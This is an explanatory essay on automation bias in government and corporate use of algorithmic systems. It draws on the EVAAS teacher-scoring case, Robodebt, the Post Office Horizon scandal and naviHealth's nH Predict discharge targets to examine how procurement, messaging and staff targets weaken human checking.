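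The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, tried to improve matters with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a system's design, data and testing. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Governments wanted to use the answers to assess risk, but vendors often treated the form as marketing or a minor obligation. The answers frequently lacked the detail about testing that buyers need. The coalition's reviews mainly checked that vendors had filled in the form, not that the answers were accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation, provided that buyers don't treat them as an evaluation.

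A sepsis model sold by Epic, an American company whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, is a well-known example of a gap between a vendor's figures and local results. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Their main measure was the chance that the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, with 0.5 being no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

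Those figures are now out of date. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The original study is still a good reason to test models locally, but it measured the model's accuracy, not how doctors and nurses responded to it.

An inflated accuracy figure could plausibly make staff check too little. In the earlier repair example, a one-minute check was worthwhile if it would expose errors in 12% of outputs, but not if it would expose them in only 2%. A worker who believes the figure is 2% when it is 12% will skip worthwhile checks. But people don't always act on their beliefs about accuracy. Students in the 1999 flight experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed its mistakes.

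### What secrecy did in Houston

A buyer can test a secret model by comparing its outputs with what later happened, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's. But if the vendor hides the calculation and its data, nobody else can check whether an individual score is correct. The Houston Independent School District in Texas had this problem with EVAAS, a system it used to evaluate teachers from 2011 to 2015. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores under licence.

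EVAAS compared the growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The difference, divided by its standard error (a measure of how much it might vary by chance), placed the teacher in one of five bands. A score below −2 meant "well below" expected growth, so scores of −2.01 and −1.99 fell into different bands, although an expert witness for the teachers said the difference between them was not meaningful. Pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15.

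The district attached serious consequences to the scores. In 2012 it made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also evaluated principals and other administrators on whether the district was getting rid of enough of them. Several teachers and their union sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little anyone could do to check a score:

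- SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the district.
- The district didn't audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so.
- The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get.
- Correcting one teacher's score meant paying SAS to analyse the whole district again, which could also change every other teacher's score.

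A check is worth making only if it could reveal an error. If nobody can inspect the calculation, even a conscientious principal with time to spare has no reason to check the score, however many mistakes there are.

Accepting a hidden calculation error isn't strictly automation bias, because the contract prevented access to the evidence that would have exposed it. But principals had other evidence of a teacher's ability from watching lessons, which they rated separately as "instructional practice". If they changed those ratings to match the EVAAS scores, the district lost a check that didn't depend on SAS.

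The teachers alleged that the district required supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the facts in dispute. He dismissed the related legal claim for other reasons, so no court decided whether the practice existed. Even if it did, principals who changed their ratings may have done so under pressure from the district while still trusting what they had seen in the classroom.

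A low score put a teacher's job at risk but didn't always lead to their leaving. The district reported that 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of ineffective teachers left in the three school years from 2011 to 2014. About three-quarters stayed each year, despite the goal of keeping no more than 15%.

In May 2017 the judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had argued that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but the judge wrote that, given the district's official goals, it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score. He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including that using EVAAS was irrational, and noted that one of their experts accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness. He held that SAS could keep its secrets,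 but that a public agency could not rely on them if that violated its employees' rights.

The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Education Week (2017) reported on the settlement that followed in October. The American Federation of Teachers, the national parent of the union in the dispute, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard, which is one side's account. The ruling was not a final verdict on EVAAS, but it undermined the idea that a buyer can sign away its ability to check a result and still act on it.

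City buyers interviewed by Johnson and colleagues described similar refusals from vendors that cited intellectual property when asked for basic information. Some vendors wouldn't provide accuracy figures by demographic group, which a city would need to find out whether errors fell mainly on certain residents.

### Features that nobody chose

Many AI tools never go through a competitive purchase. City employees can often buy a cheap tool with a government payment card, sign up for a free service, accept a donation or join another government's existing contract. Cities base the thresholds for fuller review on price because they used to treat expensive projects as the risky ones. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, likewise describes how AI features can enter existing systems through subscriptions and donations without triggering a review.

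Vendors also add AI to software cities already use. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off new features in software they couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but an organisation can't easily give up the system that holds all its case files.

A caseworker might open a file and find a new AI summary at the top before anyone has timed how long a check takes, tested the summaries on local files or decided who should hear about mistakes. Because the summary takes seconds to read and the documents take as long as before, the caseworker could easily read only the summary, especially if the caseload rises. The interviews document the loss of control over new features, but the effect on the caseworker is a reasonable guess.

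### Renewing a system that makes mistakes

Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system, which made it hard to discover its errors before committing. Three employees in Johnson and colleagues' study regretted terms they had negotiated before harms appeared. One city was having trouble reaching a vendor and found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Vendors often provided no performance evaluation after a system went live, and several employees thought monitoring was the vendor's job. Other employees monitored the systems themselves. One department that bought a gunshot detection system received neither evaluations nor advice on how to conduct them, so it had to invent its own measures. Without some monitoring, the only evidence at renewal may be that the software is running and few people have complained.

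Staff who report errors can also embarrass whoever approved the purchase. Suppose a manager promised to save 80 hours a day and has to defend the contract for another three years. A log of wrong recommendations would be useful to the organisation but awkward for the manager, who may discourage staff from adding to it or never ask for one. Staff who see this happening have less reason to look for errors. This is plausible, but the interviews with buyers don't establish it. Some buyers readily admitted their regrets to the researchers, though under pseudonyms.

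### When central purchasing adds scrutiny

Central purchasing still has advantages over letting staff choose their own tools. A central team can test a model on thousands of past cases and demand that a vendor reveal its error rates, which a caseworker can't do, and it can refuse to buy. If the team has tested a system on local cases and found very few errors, staff may be right to check less.

Johnson and colleagues found that one city's policy required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", the IT director rejected the product. Another city in their study learned from a cooperative vendor that its autonomous drones were less accurate in certain environments, and wrote rules to keep them out of those places.

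Decentralised buying often produced less scrutiny. In a city where departments had long had a lot of autonomy, an IT leader struggled to find out about cheaper purchases before departments made them. Departments that choose their own tools don't necessarily give frontline staff the choice, since a police chief may be as far from a tool's daily use as a procurement officer is.

Reviewers' power to block a purchase seems to matter most. In some cities, AI reviewers could raise concerns but not stop a purchase, and the cities bought many products that failed their own standards. Reviewers also need to see free and cheap tools. One city sent even donations through central review, while others reviewed only formal bids. Reviewers must also ask the questions that matter to the eventual user. A team that spends months on data security may still approve a system that gives staff no practical way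 to correct a mistake. Even a good review goes out of date when the vendor updates the model or the cases it handles change.

### Checklists and contract rules

Some guidance for buyers deals with automation bias directly. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) wrote *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a short guide for the UK public sector, with government research funding but without official endorsement. They narrowed 514 records to 35 systematic reviews of AI in government. Surprisingly little of that literature dealt with automation bias.

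Zerilli and colleagues also warn that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaches principles of UK administrative law. Officials who hold a discretionary power must exercise it themselves and consider the case in front of them. An official who accepts an algorithm's output without thinking may be unlawfully "fettering" that discretion, or improperly delegating it to the company that wrote the software.

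Their checklist for people who make procurement decisions has six principles:

| Principle | What it asks of a buyer |
|---|---|
| Division of labour | Make clear which parts of a task belong to the person and which to the computer |
| Complementarity | Give each the parts it does better |
| Dynamism | Allow control to pass back and forth where both can do the work safely |
| Co-evolution | Let users adapt the system as their needs change |
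| Pragmatism | Fit the system around existing working practices |
| Context-sensitivity | Weigh the other principles differently for different tasks |

Zerilli and colleagues' complementarity principle would effectively bar people from interfering with a computer's output on any part of a task where the computer is clearly better. Abbasi and colleagues' example clause would instead let staff override every recommendation. Barring interference makes sense if the buyer has good evidence that the computer is better on local cases, but it would be dangerous if the only evidence came from a brochure.

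In the office with 600 cases, dividing the work clearly between software and staff might be better than asking staff to glance at everything. If the software could safely decide 400 routine cases alone, staff could use their 20 hours to spend six minutes on each of the other 200. But the checklist gives no method for establishing that those 400 are safe to automate, and it doesn't require a test on local cases or an estimate of how long a proper review takes. It is also hard to say when a purchase has failed, because the last principle lets buyers trade off the others.

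In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced a Biden-era memo on federal agencies' use of AI with two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget. One directs agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to provide human oversight. The other, on purchasing, directs them to avoid depending on a single vendor and to stop vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without consent. The memos apply to federal agencies, so they don't bind cities like those Johnson and colleagues studied.

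The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Providers must produce technical documentation and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override an output. Public buyers can also use model contract clauses, which a network supported by the European Commission updated in 2025. However, the clauses are voluntary, and no one can enforce the high-risk duties until they take effect.

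Neither the US memos nor the AI Act sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. An agency could follow the rules on documentation, testing and override functions and still have so few staff that they get only two minutes to review each file. Contract clauses also have little effect on tools that agencies buy with a payment card, receive as donations or get through software updates, because buyers usually accept the vendor's standard terms in these cases. Johnson and colleagues concluded that city governments get most of their AI in these ways.

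## What organisations tell staff about the system

A director announcing a newly bought system might email staff that it is 95% accurate, that the leadership team is proud of it, and that the supplier has fixed some early problems. The accuracy figure changes what staff believe about the system. Staff can also infer from the leadership team's pride which opinions are welcome, so a caseworker may keep a complaint to herself. The email doesn't describe the early problems, so staff who run into one later won't recognise it.

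Messages to staff can change their beliefs about the system's accuracy, discourage criticism, and keep other users from learning about known errors. A manager can do one without the others, for example by giving an honest accuracy figure but still reacting badly to complaints. Researchers have run experiments on beliefs, but the evidence on criticism and known errors comes mostly from surveys and public inquiries.

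### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it when nothing else about the model changes. They recruited 1,994 people online to make predictions about 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, guessed whether one wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.

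The researchers had built four models with the stated accuracy scores and picked 40 dates on which all four agreed, so the figures were true and everyone saw the same predictions. A true accuracy figure from past data can therefore be of very little use in judging the cases a worker has to decide.

People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who were told a lower figure or none. Halfway through, all participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still affected them after that, but much less. Before this feedback, it explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Afterwards, it explained about 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

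In a second experiment with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the dates, and participants read that its accuracy was 60% or 90%. The higher figure again made people follow the model more at first. After the feedback, the effect persisted for the perfect model but was not significant for the one that was right 55% of the time. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies that were further apart, 50% and 90%, and the stated figure then affected people even after they had seen the model score only 55%.

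The participants were members of the public making low-stakes guesses, and Yin and colleagues caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. Participants also got unusually good feedback, since after twenty cases they each saw the model's exact score beside their own. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never learn whether the refusal was right, so she has much less evidence for correcting any accuracy figure her employer gave her.

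### Describing a system without a number

Most announcements describe what a system is like more than how often it makes errors. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had people talk to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who came to see it as caring also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

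This comparison is between people who perceived different motives, not people who read different statements. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might have decided for that reason that the AI cared. Participants were also rating a companion-like chatbot, so the comparison can't show that a warm introduction would make an accountant miss a wrong total. A point quoted in MIT News's report on the study does apply at work. Describing a conversational AI in a certain way changes how people behave towards it, which in turn changes how it responds. The researchers also warned that statements like theirs could deceive people about an AI's capabilities.

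There is less evidence on endorsement by managers. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a guide from a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, describes several studies. In South Korea, messages from supervisors increased people's intention to adopt AI. In another study, people were far more willing to use an algorithm to forecast share prices after learning that most other users did. A pilot in hospital emergency departments added nudges, including comparisons with colleagues, to an AI decision support tool, and adoption rose from 21% to 39%.

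All of these results, as the guide reports them, are about use or willingness to use. If adoption nearly doubles at a hospital, its doctors may be catching more illnesses or accepting more bad advice, and the adoption rate would be the same in either case.

### The case for enthusiasm

The Behavioural Insights Team still has a reasonable case for positive messages. Staff often ignore useful tools out of habit, or because they can't tell whether their employer approves. In the team's experiment with a chatbot on government web pages, only 40% of the people who saw it sent it a message. The guide therefore recommends a "clear, enthusiastic mandate" and a short list of what staff may and may not do. It also suggests replacing talk of productivity with concrete claims, for example that AI helps write drafts 40% faster.

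Clear permission may also make staff more honest about using AI. HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) describes experiments in which participants supervised people hired to write social media posts, and could either accept a worker's account of the hours worked or ask for proof. Workers who wrote the posts themselves had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who used AI. Explicit encouragement from the organisation substantially reduced this penalty but didn't remove it, and having no policy was about as bad as a ban. The experiments measured trust in the worker rather than in the AI's output. But a worker who hides her use of AI will also find it hard to report its mistakes, so an employer that says nothing may hear about fewer of them.

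The guide distinguishes trust, which is a feeling, from trustworthiness, which an organisation can test, and says leaders should assess a system's reliability before they try to build trust in it. It also recommends publicising disappointing results and warns that rewarding the quantity of use can backfire. Its list of techniques is less convincing. It recommends giving AI tools human-like cues and cites a finding that non-technical users respond better to a tool presented as superhuman. These methods would raise trust in a bad system just as well as in a good one. The guide advises leaders to monitor the risk of over-reliance as adoption deepens instead of imposing "premature restrictions", which is sensible only if the people who see problems are willing to mention them.

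One small result in the guide suggests that organisations can be candid about AI's risks without greatly reducing trust in it. In the same chatbot experiment, every version of the chatbot increased trust in AI, by 7 to 13 percentage points, and mentioning the risks didn't affect that trust.

### When the system really is accurate

Enthusiastic messages are easier to defend when they are true, because they can correct under-reliance on an accurate system. In one part of the speed-dating research, the model was always right, so anyone who ended up disagreeing with it was wrong. People who read that its accuracy was 60% followed it less than those who read 90%, and so gave fewer correct answers.

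But an accurate average can still mislead. In the earlier example of one-minute checks and ten-minute repairs, a check saved time only if it had more than a 10% chance of exposing an error. Suppose a benefits office's software is wrong on 5% of files overall. One file in ten belongs to a self-employed person, and the software is wrong on 32% of those files and 2% of the rest. Staff who hear only that the software is 95% accurate would reasonably stop checking. Checking a self-employed person's file would take one minute and save an average of 3.2 minutes of repair work, but the staff have no reason to single those files out.

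The director could fix this by giving two figures instead of one, but she may first need a caseworker to tell her that the software keeps getting self-employed people's cases wrong. If her enthusiasm has made that awkward to say, her message will keep causing avoidable errors even though it is true. The same problem arises when a system was accurate at launch but has since become worse. The strongest objection to cheerful messaging is therefore that it can discourage staff from reporting where the system fails, even when it gives them the correct average.

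### Which opinions are welcome

TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) reports on a survey in which 34% of workers said they had avoided giving negative feedback about AI because their leaders encouraged its adoption. In the same survey, 39% said they had told a manager about their use of AI even though they believed it hadn't helped, and 31% said they had kept using it after deciding that it improved neither speed nor quality.

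The survey came from JobAssist. According to JobAssist (2026), a company of that name sells an AI service that automates job applications, so this is probably commercial research from a firm with an interest in the subject. TechRadar doesn't give the sample size, the country, the dates or the wording of the questions. Even if the 34% is accurate, it counts people who held something back at least once, so it doesn't measure how much criticism goes unsaid. Some of these workers may only have found the tool annoying, without having noticed an error.

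LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026), a better-documented survey of 3,001 professional employees, suggests similar pressure. In it, 48% worried that others would judge them for not using AI enough, and 20% worried about being judged for using it. Worry about using AI too little could make employees reluctant to complain about it, since complaints may sound like excuses for not using it. But the survey didn't measure whether worried employees let more mistakes through.

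Rewards for using AI would presumably strengthen this pressure. Even without rewards, staff notice what happened to the last person who complained, and Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example of complaints that had no effect.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated debt-collection scheme for welfare payments that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. Anyone could do the central calculation by hand, and the scheme did not use modern AI.

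Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights in which she earned nothing, so the system calculates that she was overpaid. Before Robodebt, staff tended to check such discrepancies against payslips or with employers. Robodebt largely shifted the burden of disproving a debt to the person said to owe it.

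The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts by averaging income did not comply with the law. Officials went ahead anyway, and the proposal that ministers considered did not disclose the advice.

In early 2017, when the scheme was widely covered in the news, the Department of Human Services said it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, a frontline compliance officer there, knew that it had, because she had worked on debts before the change and could see what the new process left out. She objected internally and wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but the department kept using averages until November 2019. By then it had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Holmes found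 that Campbell did nothing of substance when she was exposed to information about the illegality of averaging.

Taylor checked the machine's output, found the fault and reported it, as a good human overseer should, and the failure came after her report. Her colleagues may have stopped looking for errors, like the caseworker who no longer opened payslips, but the inquiry didn't measure how carefully staff checked files before and after anyone objected.

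Outside criticism didn't reach most staff either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department didn't change its practice, and it didn't file an appeal, which would have made the question public. The people who won had their debts reconsidered, but everyone else with the same kind of debt, and most of the staff handling those debts, had no way to learn that the argument had worked.

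Robodebt also can't be blamed on messaging alone. Officials who admitted the fault would have had to give up the large budget savings the scheme promised, so they might have ignored Taylor even if nobody had defended the scheme to staff.

### Horizon

The British Post Office kept users of its Horizon accounting system from learning about one another's problems. It began introducing Horizon, supplied by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The system, which was not AI, recorded sales and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster, who usually ran the branch as an independent contractor, to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

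Horizon had bugs that could show shortfalls when no money was missing. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its final report (2025) that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make such errors. The Post Office nonetheless maintained, for all practical purposes, that the data was always accurate. Williams estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data.

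The Post Office repeatedly described Horizon as "robust". In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote an internal report defending the system against challenges to its integrity. He later told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him for reasons to be confident in Horizon, not for a balanced investigation. Ismay also warned in the report that an independent review could make the Post Office appear to doubt its own system and so affect its prosecutions. A report written on those terms was very unlikely to reach any other conclusion, but colleagues could then cite it as evidence.

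The same year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 62 branches. It could make the accounts on a sub-postmaster's screen look balanced while the central records showed a discrepancy, so sub-postmasters with unexplained shortfalls needed to know about it. Notes from the discussion recorded the worry that if the problem became widely known, branches might lose confidence in Horizon and blame it for future discrepancies.

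Many sub-postmasters were told that nobody else was having trouble. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. She has said that the Post Office told her she was the only one. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others.

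When thousands of branches use the same software without difficulty and one has a shortfall, a mistake or theft at that branch is a sensible first guess. If dozens of others have reported similar shortfalls, the software becomes a much more likely cause. The false assurance that they were the only ones kept sub-postmasters, their lawyers and the courts from making this comparison. Some sub-postmasters came to doubt themselves or their staff.

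A high overall accuracy rate also did not establish that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that branches produce a million sets of accounts, and Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in 100 of them while another 300 have real shortfalls. The system is right 99.99% of the time, but a quarter of the shortfalls it shows are false. Somebody could therefore sincerely call Horizon robust and still be dangerously wrong about an individual case. This example assumes a very accurate system, but in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, though he thought much better of the version then in use.

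Most sub-postmasters don't fit the definition of automation bias. Many disputed Horizon's figures for years but lacked access to the data that would have proved them right. The definition fits some Post Office investigators better, since they often relied on Horizon's totals without obtaining the detailed transaction records. But the Post Office also had money and past convictions to protect, so we can't tell from the inquiry evidence who believed the official line and who just found it convenient.

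### How missing reports improve the record

Organisations often judge a system by the errors that staff report. An error gets into that record only if somebody notices it and then mentions it, so

reported error rate = true error rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose an AI tool makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, a true error rate of 5%. Staff notice 40% of the mistakes and report them all, so the log shows 200 mistakes, a reported error rate of 2%. Then a director announces that she is pleased with the tool, and staff begin to report only a quarter of the mistakes they notice. Over the next 10,000 outputs, the log shows 50 mistakes, and the reported rate falls to 0.5% while the true rate is still 5%.

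The director sees a fourfold improvement and announces that the tool is 99.5% accurate. If staff believe her and check less, they might notice only 20% of the mistakes, and the next log will contain 25. Reported accuracy will then be 99.75%, although the tool still makes 500 mistakes. Each announcement discourages checking and so helps to produce the evidence for the next one, even if nobody lies. In the speed-dating experiments, seeing a model's actual performance weakened the effect of its advertised accuracy. Here the performance figures depend on what staff believe and are willing to say, so they can't weaken the effect of the director's claim in the same way.

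This loop is possible given the arithmetic, but no study discussed here has traced it through an actual workplace. There are signs that each step could happen. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. More than half had avoided revealing that they used it. If nobody knows that AI was involved, any mistake that is found will probably be blamed on the employee.

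Staff reports can also overstate a system's faults. In a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, half of them executives, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy (Fortune, 2026). Most of this behaviour, such as using unapproved tools or refusing to use AI at all, had little to do with error reports. But some workers said they had tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective. A manager who treats every complaint as proof of a fault could abandon a good system because a few people dislike it.

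Protected reporting channels may lead staff to report more errors, but staff can't report errors they haven't noticed. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of outputs, including ones that drew no complaint. If 5% of outputs contain a mistake, a careful check of 200 should find about ten, regardless of what the director has told staff about the tool.

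## Targets for agreement, speed and AI use

Checking a random sample of outputs takes time and expertise. Managers can more easily count what the software already logs, such as how often staff agreed with its outputs, how many cases they closed, or how often they opened the software. Any of these counts can become a target. These targets have quite different effects on a caseworker who doubts an output, though people tend to lump them together as pressure to use AI.

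An agreement target rewards employees for decisions that match the AI system's answers, or penalises them for departing from those answers. An output target rewards them for finishing more work. A use target rewards them for using the system, regardless of what they think of its answers.

The earlier model of overriding helps to separate them. In an office that blames both kinds of mistake equally, at 10 units each, and has no override form, a caseworker overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. Suppose her employer docks her 4 units for every override, including the correct ones. Her threshold rises from 50% to (4 + 10) ÷ (10 + 10), or 70%. If the penalty is 10 units, the threshold reaches 100%, and she gains nothing by overriding even an output she knows is wrong.

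An output target makes her time more valuable. In the same office, with a system that is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect check was worth up to 0.5 units to her. If a check takes three minutes and each minute is worth 0.1 units, she gives up 0.3 units to check, so she does it. If a new quota doubles the value of a minute, she would have to give up 0.6 units, so she stops checking. She will then notice fewer errors, even though her employer hasn't discouraged disagreement and she can still override any error she does notice.

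A use target rewards her for opening the software, whether she follows its output or overrides it, so it should not change her checking or overriding. This no longer holds if the employer assumes that the software saves time and raises her quota to match, or if the employer measures "use" by how many of the software's suggestions she accepts, which makes the use target an agreement target.

### naviHealth's predicted discharge dates

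The most detailed account of an agreement target comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for rehabilitation in a nursing home, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients and estimates how many days the patient will stay.

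In a 2023 series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. They reported that naviHealth's case managers gathered a patient's records, ran the algorithm, and either pressed for more care or recommended that the insurer stop paying. One of the company's physicians made the final decision.

According to the documents, naviHealth set case managers a target for 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The company calculated the percentage across a group of patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten people, they could stay no more than 101 days between them.

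The target may have tightened less between 2022 and 2023 than it seems. The 2023 target included "short stays", when a patient soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document didn't mention them. Short stays bring the total down and leave more room for long ones. They also create an odd incentive, since a patient who deteriorated and returned to hospital early would help a case manager meet the target.

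The target was also one-sided, because it penalised only days beyond the algorithm's prediction. A pure agreement target would have penalised stays much shorter than predicted too, so this was in effect a cost target that used the prediction as its reference point.

### A small allowance for a large caseload

STAT's reporters watched a case manager who had 27 patients, and nH Predict projected a 17-day stay for the man whose file was open. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be about four and a half days. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed that allowance unless another went home early, and the case manager would bear the consequences even if the extra week was plainly justified.

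Luck would also matter a lot. Suppose nH Predict is right on average but, because people recover at different speeds, individual stays have a standard deviation of eight days around the projection (an invented figure). The total for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days. A case manager who made every decision correctly would exceed the 1% allowance about 46% of the time. With 300 patients, she would still exceed it about 36% of the time, and with 10,000, less than 2% of the time.

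A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the company based the 1% target on company-wide data. The target makes statistical sense at that scale, but one of the documents listed it among an individual case manager's goals for the year, and a presentation tracked a group of employees against it monthly. Whether one case manager met a 1% target would depend largely on luck, or on how hard she pushed people to leave.

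Former case managers said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on the number of patients she handled each day. Her account involves both an agreement target and pressure to work faster, so it doesn't establish which of them led to her firing.

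The company disputes much of this. The spokesperson said that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give staff an incentive to do so, and that medical directors decide when to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria.

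Even if that is true, the target could still have discouraged questioning. A physician can personally make every decision and still see few requests for more time if case managers have learned not to send them. The case managers Ross and Herman interviewed said that naviHealth turned down most of the requests to extend a stay that staff dared to make.

### Bias, obedience or neither?

Lynch mostly describes compliance. When a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery reached his projected discharge date, he couldn't manage the stairs at home. A manager told Lynch to ask whether the nursing home had trained him to go up and down them while seated. She did, though she felt terrible about asking and hadn't placed too much trust in the algorithm.

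The complaints about one of the company's physicians come closer to automation bias. In 2021 staff in at least two states protested that the company was cutting off seriously ill patients whom they had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that physician relied on the projected date and skipped the notes, he or she ignored the kind of available evidence that the definition of automation bias refers to. But the physician may have had too many files, or have read Medicare's rules more strictly than the case managers did. naviHealth said it was unaware of the complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case. The episode also came before 2022, the year of the earliest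 target in the documents, so that target can't explain it.

Other practices set no percentage target but still made the algorithm harder to question. A training document told case managers what to say when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave. Part of the reply was that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people around the country, and "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said it wrote the document to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is reasonable if the case manager is free to accept the answer, but a case manager with four and a half spare days for 27 patients has very little freedom to do so.

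Managers also watched how many patients appealed. A patient who loses coverage can appeal to an outside contractor, and a successful appeal is one of the few signs a company gets that a denial may have been wrong. Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing and asked whether she was finding out why. Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could restart its review. A spokesperson said that the company asked about appeals to improve its service, and that a second denial could be justified, for example if a wheelchair ramp had been installed at the patient's home.

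### What the Senate and the courts have established

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers denied care after hospital stays. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the report's main finding about UnitedHealth's insurance arm was that its denial rate for this care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

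That finding comes from investigators and is much firmer than a former employee's recollection, but it concerns denials in general and can't isolate the effect of a staff target. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth the following year, expanded its clinical staff and standardised their training. Until November 2023, naviHealth also had rules that stopped frontline clinicians from approving certain requests themselves. For example, they had to send most requests from permanent nursing-home residents to a physician, and staff said the physicians usually refused them. naviHealth disputed that description and said it sent those cases to physicians because they were complicated.

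Patients and their families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and the other plaintiffs allege that the company used 1% targets to limit employees' discretion and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. They cite STAT's article for this. They repeat the discipline claim elsewhere "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they expect to prove later. The lawsuit therefore adds no independent evidence that the targets existed or that anyone lost a job over them.

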